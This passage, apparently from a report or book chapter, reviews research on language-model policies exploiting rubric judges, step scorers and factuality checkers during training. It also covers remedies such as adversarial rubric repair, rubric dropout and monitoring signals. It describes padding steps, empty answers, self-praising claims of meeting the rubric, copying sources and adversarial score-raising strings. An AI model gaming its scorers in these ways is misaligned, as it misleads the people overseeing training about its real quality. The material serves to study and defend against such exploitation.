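A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out important faults. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical policy trained with the strong judge. They had the panel compare its answers with those of the untrained model, first with the rubrics and then without them.

With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without them, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4 per cent. They also marked separate qualities from 1 to 7 when they had no rubric. These are the average changes after training:

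| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics help explain the disagreement. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2 per cent of the weight went to criteria for which the judge checks that something is present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6 per cent went to criteria for which the judge must look for errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing every way it could go wrong.

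During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. With the weights above, the rise adds about 13.4 points to the score (0.902 × 14.9) and the fall subtracts about 0.2 (0.086 × 2.0). The answers could therefore get worse on every fault the rubric mentioned and still score much higher. They also became longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones.

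A rubric for the bus question might give credit for mentioning running costs, purchase price, charging, range and funding. A model trained against that rubric could mention all five and invent the figures for each. Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would have to give the answer full marks, unless a criterion penalized invented figures.

Overall quality fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one. In medicine it fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one, and in science by 0.31 and 1.65. But even in science, the model trained with the strong judge beat the untrained model on only 37.6 per cent of questions when the panel had no rubric.

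Language models made all these comparisons, so they don't show what doctors or patients would prefer. A doctor might accept a long answer that covers a rare complication. The evidence about the cause is only correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on rubrics with more penalties. Presence criteria make up 76.1 per cent of HealthBench's weight, so it can't resolve the question, and the strong judge's policy may have improved steadily on it partly because of the same bias towards including more.

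### Training against step scorers

Mathematics gives a clearer test because researchers can check the answers. Tiwari and colleagues trained a very small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from AIME, a US school competition, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork scorer in one run and the Qwen scorer in another.

With the Skywork scorer, the training score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but the policy wrote elaborate, faulty solutions, and the share of correct answers never exceeded 3 to 4 per cent. With the Qwen scorer, the training score reached 1.0 within 100 steps, but accuracy was zero because the policy had stopped solving the problems and wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

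That sentence contains no mathematical error, so the Qwen scorer correctly detected none. The problem was using an error detector as a complete measure of a solution. A solution's score was that of its lowest-scoring step, so adding steps could lower the score but never raise it, and the safest output was one with no substantive content.

To find out what the Skywork scorer had rewarded, Tiwari and colleagues took the trained policy's solutions to new problems and reworded them without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the policy's average score from 0.246 to 0.641. The rewording lowered it to 0.472, which removed 43 per cent of the gain. The researchers attribute that part of the gain to style.

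Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the scores of a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average. If the smaller model is similar, a test on ordinary text would have missed a weakness that training later exposed. The other 57 per cent of the gain remained after rewording, but almost none of the solutions were correct, so the scorer must also have rewarded something in the content that didn't lead to the right answer.

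A scorer's result on one test can be a poor guide to its result on another. Tiwari and colleagues used the scorers' own calculations to search for strings of up to 100 words or symbols that would raise the score of a faulty solution. The best string for the small Skywork scorer raised the average score it gave on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The best string for the Qwen scorer lowered its score from 0.287 to 0.245, even though this was the scorer that gave full marks to an empty sentence.

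These runs show that the score could reach its maximum without any improvement in accuracy. The policy's accuracy was close to zero throughout, so the runs are not evidence that training made it worse at mathematics. A model that small may have had almost no correct solutions for training to reinforce.

A larger policy found other ways to raise step scores. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a scorer that checks each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. One version of the training score combined the two:

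score = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

The policy began splitting simple operations into many small steps. The effect is easiest to see with the step scores used earlier, 0.9, 0.95, 0.2 and 0.9:

| Steps | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| The original four | 0.74 | 0.2 |
| The original four and six trivial steps at 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.2 |

In the formula above, a wrong solution with 3 of 4 steps correct scores 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.30. Adding six correct but trivial steps raises the mean from 0.75 to 0.9 and the score to 0.36, although the faulty step is still there. If every other solution in the group is wrong and scores 0.30, GRPO reinforces the padded one because its score is above the group average.

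Another version of the training score divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The policy then put its whole solution into a single step, because one accepted step earned the full 1.0. Without limits on the format, it also learned to add an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The scorer judged that problem instead of the assigned one and gave full marks. Meanwhile, accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero.

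Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding agreement among the policy's own answers. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the most common answer counted as correct. This worked about as well as training on the true answers until about step 150, when the policy began giving the same wrong answer every time.

Training against a step scorer can still work well. When Rahman and colleagues fixed the format and used only the final verdict, the policy solved an average of 47.4 per cent of problems across six benchmarks, up from 34.5 per cent before this training. A policy trained on the true answers solved 43.9 per cent. Checking the steps may have helped because it can reject a lucky guess that an answer key would reward. The lead over the answer key is small enough that repeated runs might change it, but the gain over the starting point is substantial.

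The best scorer for training explained its view of each step and had an F1 of 65.7 on ProcessBench. A version that gave only verdicts found errors better, with an F1 of 67.5, but the policy trained on it reached only 44.1 per cent. Developers therefore can't choose a scorer for training from its benchmark results alone.

### Training on factual precision

A policy can raise its factual precision by learning more facts or by making fewer claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that rewarding precision alone led to much shorter and less detailed answers. An answer that states one safe fact gets the same perfect score as an answer that states 50 correct ones, and it is much easier to produce.

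Rewarding detail as well fixed the length problem, but a policy could then earn reward for precise, detailed answers that said little about the subject of the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a policy in one early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues therefore combined three terms:

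score = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × B

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the number of all claims. *B* is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ weight detail and the judge's preference. The 1 in the first term prevents division by zero but also slightly favours longer answers. Four supported claims out of four give 0.8, while 19 out of 19 give 0.95.

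They report that this training cut the share of unsupported claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks and increased the number of supported claims by 23 per cent. The judge also preferred the new answers to the original model's at least half the time. But the main test was another version of the same claim checker, and neither version checks relevance.

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the result with a tenth of the training. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8 to 36.9 per cent, and the number of supported claims fell. With so little training, the attempt does not refute the original finding.

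Supported but irrelevant claims also appeared in 36 per cent of the policy's biographies, and the training score rose with the number of such claims. The score therefore rewards irrelevant facts, but these results do not show that the policy learned to add them. Among the methods that produced long answers, the share of biographies with irrelevant claims ranged from 36 to 46 per cent, which puts this policy at the bottom.

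Another of the five methods, FAITH, has the opposite problem. Its training score was designed for short questions with known answers. When Amatya and colleagues prompted the trained model for biographies, it made an average of 0.6 claims per biography. It had the highest precision of any method but the lowest F1@K, which also counts supported claims.

A policy that answers from documents can also copy them. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages supported. The table shows the results on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers:

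| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Supported sentences (training score) | 87.1% | 98.9% |
| Text copied from the passages | 38.8% | 72.8% |
| Words per answer | 74 | 14 |
| Match with the reference answers | 45.5% | 27.6% |

Copying pays because a copied sentence is almost certain to have support. If ρ is the share of sentences that the policy copies, the score is:

score = support rate of its own sentences + ρ × (support rate of copied sentences − support rate of its own sentences)

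In a collection with human labels, the passages failed to support 12.2 per cent of the sentences that models wrote themselves and 1.9 per cent of the sentences they copied. At those rates, a policy that copied nothing would score 0.878. It would score 0.930 if it copied half its sentences and 0.981 if it copied all of them, without getting any better at writing reliable sentences of its own.

Copying is sometimes appropriate. If a council wants to know what is in the trial report, quoting the figure is safer than paraphrasing it. But 14 words can't hold much information, and the fall in matches with the reference answers confirms that useful information was lost. Copying the report into the bus text also wouldn't show that a result from one route applies to the whole fleet.

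### How far the evidence reaches

Mathematics, medicine and factual questions, including biographies, supply most of this evidence. Most of the policies are also small. The table gives their size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model:

| Study | Task | Size of policy | Main check on the training score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Instructions and health questions | 4 | The judge without the bonus |
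| Mahmoud and colleagues | Medical and science questions | 7, 14 and 32 | Three language models |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Mathematics | 1.5 | Correct answers |
| Rahman and colleagues | Mathematics | 7 | Correct answers |
| Amatya and colleagues | Biographies and other factual questions | 8 | Claim checks, with and without a test of relevance |
| Pham and colleagues | Questions answered from passages | 3 to 9 | Other checkers and reference answers |

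Larger policies may behave differently. They can produce more good answers for training to reinforce, but also a wider range of text that exploits a scorer. The only direct comparison of sizes is in the medical runs with the weak judge, where the exploitation rate started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points for each of the policies, which had 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. This suggests that size alone does not prevent exploitation, at least up to 32 billion parameters.

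Repeated training runs are also rare. Mahmoud and colleagues trained one policy for each combination of judge and field, and Amatya and colleagues trained each method once. In another run, the model could start exploiting the scorer earlier or later, or exploit it in a different way.

None of these seven studies used a scorer of argument quality, or one based on argument mining, to train a model to write arguments, so applying their results to the bus text is an inference. The medical and science runs are the closest match because they used rubrics and language-model judges on open-ended answers. A rubric that mostly rewards the presence of claims, evidence and replies would have the same imbalance as the medical rubrics and would probably encourage the same kind of padding.

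Exploitation of the scorer would be harder to measure in argument than in mathematics, because questions that call for argument usually have no answer key and even experts often disagree about how good an argument is. A developer would need several experts to rate many texts to tell whether a model's arguments had stopped improving while its training score continued to rise.

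## Making exploitation harder and noticing it

Developers can fix a rubric before training, vary or constrain the score during training, and require evidence before a judge gives credit. No test so far shows that these measures eliminate exploitation, so developers also have to monitor training for it. The tests used medical, scientific and general questions, so extending their results to arguments is again an inference.

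### Repairing the rubric before training

One way to find the weaknesses in a rubric is to try to cheat it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automated this with a system called RubricArmor. A language model first writes a rubric from the question alone, and the system then repeats these steps:

1. An attacker model writes a response that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect, and names the defect.
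2. A judge scores the response against the rubric. If it gets full marks, a second judge decides whether the defect is real and serious.
3. If it is, a repair model revises the rubric.
4. The first judge scores the same response again. The system keeps the revision only if the response now fails a criterion and a review model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. For the bus question, a rubric might require only that the text answer an objection, so the attacker could answer the trivial objection about the colour of the buses. A repaired criterion might require a reply to an objection that, if unanswered, would be a good reason not to buy the buses.

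Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested how often a rubric gave the better of two responses the higher score, averaged over nine sets of questions:

| How the rubric was made | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Directly from the question | 70.1 |
| The attacker describes possible defects but writes no response | 71.7 |
| The attacker writes a response without a deliberate defect | 72.8 |
| Best earlier method | 74.0 |
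| Full RubricArmor | 77.1 |

Most of the gain therefore depends on having an actual bad response that passes the rubric. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark), so the criteria themselves must have improved. Policies trained on these rubrics also had the best results on 13 of 15 measures, though often by small margins. They kept their lead in comparisons that controlled for length and style, but this is only indirect evidence that they exploited the rubrics less.

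Each rubric takes many model calls, but developers make them only once. A more serious risk is that the second judge misclassifies a sound response as defective, because the repaired rubric may then penalise good answers.

A harder test uses questions that the available evidence can't answer. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 169 such tasks. An equivalent for the bus text would supply the report on one route and ask for the exact saving across the whole fleet, and the only honest response would be that the report doesn't give that figure.

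One task required the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents reported no prevention trials. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full credit for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. An answer written to suit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

A rubric failed the test if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as a prepared honest one. A separate model decided whether the answer was dishonest, using a certificate that listed what the documents did and didn't support. On 150 of the tasks, rubrics written by 11 language models failed 8 to 26 per cent of the time. On 45 especially hard tasks, they failed 36 to 98 per cent of the time, while rubrics based on the certificates never failed. When three of the models were told to reward faithful use of evidence, their rubrics still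 failed 22, 36 and 49 per cent of the time on the hard tasks.

A model's average record also doesn't reliably predict how any one of its rubrics will perform. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and on 27 tasks some of the rubrics passed and others failed. Developers should therefore test the rubric they plan to train on. They should include answerable questions in the test, as Qin and colleagues did with 48 controls, because a rubric that rewarded every refusal would pass a test containing only impossible questions.

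### Varying the score during training

A fixed rubric lets a policy learn what reliably earns credit. If many rubrics include "well organised", for example, the policy can open every answer with a bulleted summary and get the credit each time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random share of the criteria at each training step and calculates the score from the rest. Within a step, all answers to the same question are scored on the same criteria, so no answer scores higher because its criteria were easier. The judge still marks the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

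If half the criteria are hidden, an answer that beats the others only because it meets a single criterion loses its lead about half the time, while an answer that leads on ten criteria still leads on about five. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as the intuition behind the method and don't claim to have established it.

They trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the reference score, on different questions with different rubrics. These are the reference scores, in per cent, for policies with 8 billion parameters:

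| Criteria hidden | Medicine: best | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: best | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In both fields, stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have given a higher score than continuing with dropout. Finding that checkpoint requires a reference score, so dropout is more useful to a developer who can't check often.

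The 1.9-point gain in medicine shown in the table could be due to chance. Yang, Guo and colleagues did one medical run twice, with a smaller policy and half the criteria hidden, and the late reference scores were 26.2 and 23.1. That 3.1-point difference is larger than the gain, and the lower score is no better than the 23.2 for the same policy without dropout. The 7-point gain in science is stronger evidence, though it also comes from single runs.

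Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50 per cent chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and hides them together, so the reward disappears half the time. It did better than ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8-point gain comes from the later of two pairs of runs, and in the earlier pair Block Dropout did 1.1 points worse.

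Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead repairs the rubric during training. At each step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a good answer prepared in advance. If the policy earned credit through a trick, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a rule against the trick. Any answer that breaks such a rule scores zero, however well it meets the other criteria. If the judge finds no trick, it turns the most important difference in quality between the two answers into a criterion.

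Li, Song and colleagues report that, of the methods tested, only theirs produced a policy that kept improving throughout 300 steps when compared with the prepared answers. The method needs a reliable prepared answer, and a good answer can lose its whole score if the judge wrongly detects a trick. The changing rubric also makes training scores from different steps hard to compare, so a developer should keep the reference rubric fixed.

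### Terms for relevance, length and steps

A relevance term stops a policy from earning credit for true statements that don't help answer the question. If an answer makes 12 supported claims but only two concern the question, its factual precision is 12/12, while the share of claims that are both supported and relevant is 2/12, or 0.17. A judge still has to decide what is relevant, and a policy might learn to get its claims marked relevant by naming the subject in every sentence.

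Length penalties make padding less effective at raising scores. If the penalty is 0.001 for each word over 300, a 500-word answer loses 0.2, so 200 words of padding that would have raised the score by 0.1 now lower it by 0.1. But 200 useful words about charging and range that would have raised it by 0.15 now lower it by 0.05. A developer should base the limit on the length of good answers to the same kind of question.

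A penalty on the number of steps works similarly. In the earlier example, six trivial steps raised a wrong solution's score from 0.30 to 0.36, and a penalty of 0.01 per added step would cancel the gain. But the penalty would also encourage a policy to pack its reasoning into fewer, longer steps, which are harder to check. A fixed step format partly prevents this.

### Requiring evidence for credit

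Judges sometimes give a text credit for containing claims about its own quality. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found this in *OPD Before RL* while comparing two ways to prepare a policy for training on rubric scores. One policy learned to imitate complete answers from a stronger model that had access to the rubric. The other wrote its own answers and learned from the stronger model's predictions for each next word, a method called on-policy distillation.

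One task was to derive a formula in statistical physics. The policy that had imitated complete answers generated claims that its answer presented the derivation, was "at least 7000 words long", and met the rubric. The judge gave the answer full marks. The other policy generated actual formulas and scored 0.648.

To measure the effect, Wang, Shi and colleagues searched answers from step 600 for claims that they were correct or met the rubric. The same judge regraded only the flagged answers. It had to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met, and it couldn't give credit for such claims alone. The researchers then removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer.

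| Preparation | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating complete answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

In the first row, the flagged answers lost an average of about 0.57. The judge's new verdicts alone lowered the overall score to 0.422, and checking the quotations lowered it by only another 0.018. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of requiring quotations from that of banning credit for self-praise, because the judge received both instructions together.

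The second row shows that few of those answers made such claims. Because the stricter judge regraded so few answers, the row gives little evidence about whether that judge is fair to good ones. A developer could test this by having the judge regrade a random sample of unflagged answers and comparing the results with human marks.

The search also has to cover more than one trick. In another run, the policy wrote instructions for an answer instead of answering. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote "Provide a quantitative example" and still got full marks. A rule for detecting such instructions flagged 42.6 per cent of answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. A penalty for overlong answers is not enough to prevent these tricks, because the study's default training settings already included one.

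Quoting works best for criteria that ask for particular content. It can't show that a text contains no invented figures, because there is no sentence to quote. It also doesn't show that a quoted sentence is true. If the writer of the bus text had made up the trial, the judge could still quote statement 3 as evidence.

### Signs to watch during training

The most direct way to notice exploitation is to track the reference score alongside the training score. Yang, Guo and colleagues calculated both every 20 steps. In their ordinary medical run, the reference score peaked at about step 240, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72 per cent. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. The reference judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so they used it only for these checks.

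The trend matters more than the size of the gap. A reference judge that is always 10 points too strict lowers its whole curve by 10 points, which can't make the curve fall while the other rises. But a judge whose errors change with the policy's writing could produce a false alarm.

Mahmoud and colleagues devised a cheaper sign, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

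gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

A token is a word or part of a word. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric. The time to stop is when the gap peaks and starts to level off or fall.

In four training runs, the gap's correlation with the reference score was 0.91 to 0.97. In every run, the gap and the reference score peaked within 100 steps of each other, while the training score kept rising until the end or close to it. The timing of the peaks is better evidence than the correlations, because any two measures that rise and then level off together will correlate strongly.

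The self-internalization gap can't reveal an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept moving towards zero until training ended, even though the reference panel preferred the untrained model's answers when judging without rubrics.

Wang, Hao and colleagues used a language-model agent to look for the exploit itself in training logs. The logs contained the questions, answers, scores and rubrics, but no information about the judge's hidden bias. The agent compared early and late answers, guessed what the policy had started to exploit, measured how often the exploit appeared, and narrowed down when it began. On the six runs with known exploitation, the best version's estimate of the starting point was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six.

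The detector only had to find one deliberately added bias at a time, in runs of one small model. All six runs contained exploitation, so they can't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

Human reviewers can catch problems that the automated checks miss. They should compare answers from two checkpoints in random order, without seeing the scores, the rubric or which checkpoint is later. Some pairs should include the untrained model's answers, in case quality has been falling since training began. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a 55 to 45 result doesn't justify changing the training.

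### A monitoring routine

Suppose a developer trains a policy to argue about public spending and checks it every 100 steps on questions kept out of training. These numbers are invented:

| Step | Training score | Reference score | Self-internalization gap | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.42 | −0.40 | 220 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.28 | 250 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 290 |
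| 300 | 0.78 | 0.58 | −0.19 | 410 |
| 400 | 0.85 | 0.54 | −0.23 | 560 |

Up to step 200, both scores rise, so the developer can continue, saving a copy of the policy at each check. At step 300, the reference score has stalled and answers are 41 per cent longer. One flat reading may be chance, so the developer should score more questions and read the answers that gained the most. By step 400, the reference score and the self-internalization gap have both fallen, so the developer should stop and return to the copy from step 200.

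What to change before restarting depends on what the developer finds:

| Sign | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The training judge credits content that isn't in the text | The judge | Require quotations or use a stronger judge |
| Both judges apply the rubric correctly, but reviewers prefer earlier answers | The rubric | Add the missing faults and test the rubric with new attacks |
| Answers get longer without better reasons | The score rewards padding | Add a relevance term or a length penalty |
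| The reference score falls, but reviewers prefer later answers | Possibly the reference judge | Compare its verdicts with human labels before acting on them |

The developer should also keep one set of questions for a final test, because choosing the checkpoint with the highest reference score favours checkpoints that scored well by chance on the questions used to choose it.

### When judges share the same faults

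A reference judge may have the same weaknesses as the training judge. If both reward claims of thoroughness in a text, both scores rise and no gap appears between them. A second judge helps only where its mistakes differ from the first one's. A judge from another model family may share fewer of the training judge's weaknesses, but the developer can't assume that their errors are independent.

Disagreement between judges from different model families is useful but hard to interpret. At least one judge must be wrong if the criterion is a clear yes-or-no question, though the disagreement doesn't show which one. If the criterion is vague, both judges may have read it reasonably.

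Qin and colleagues found that the failure rate depended on which model checked whether an attack was dishonest. For the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, the rate was 33.3 per cent with Claude Opus 5, 75.6 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.7 per cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected three of the 45 prepared honest answers, perhaps because it was too strict or because those answers had faults.

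All three models flagged the 15 attacks that Claude Opus 5 had flagged. That makes those 15 more credible, but all the models relied on the same certificates, so an error in a certificate could have misled all of them. Similarly, two judges from different model families can agree on a bad verdict because they apply the same bad criterion.

Human reviewers should therefore check some of the verdicts the judges agree on, as well as those they disagree on. If both judges credit 1,000 criteria and reviewers find that 12 in a random sample of 100 are not met, about 120 of the 1,000 credits are probably wrong, and comparing the judges would not have revealed any of them.
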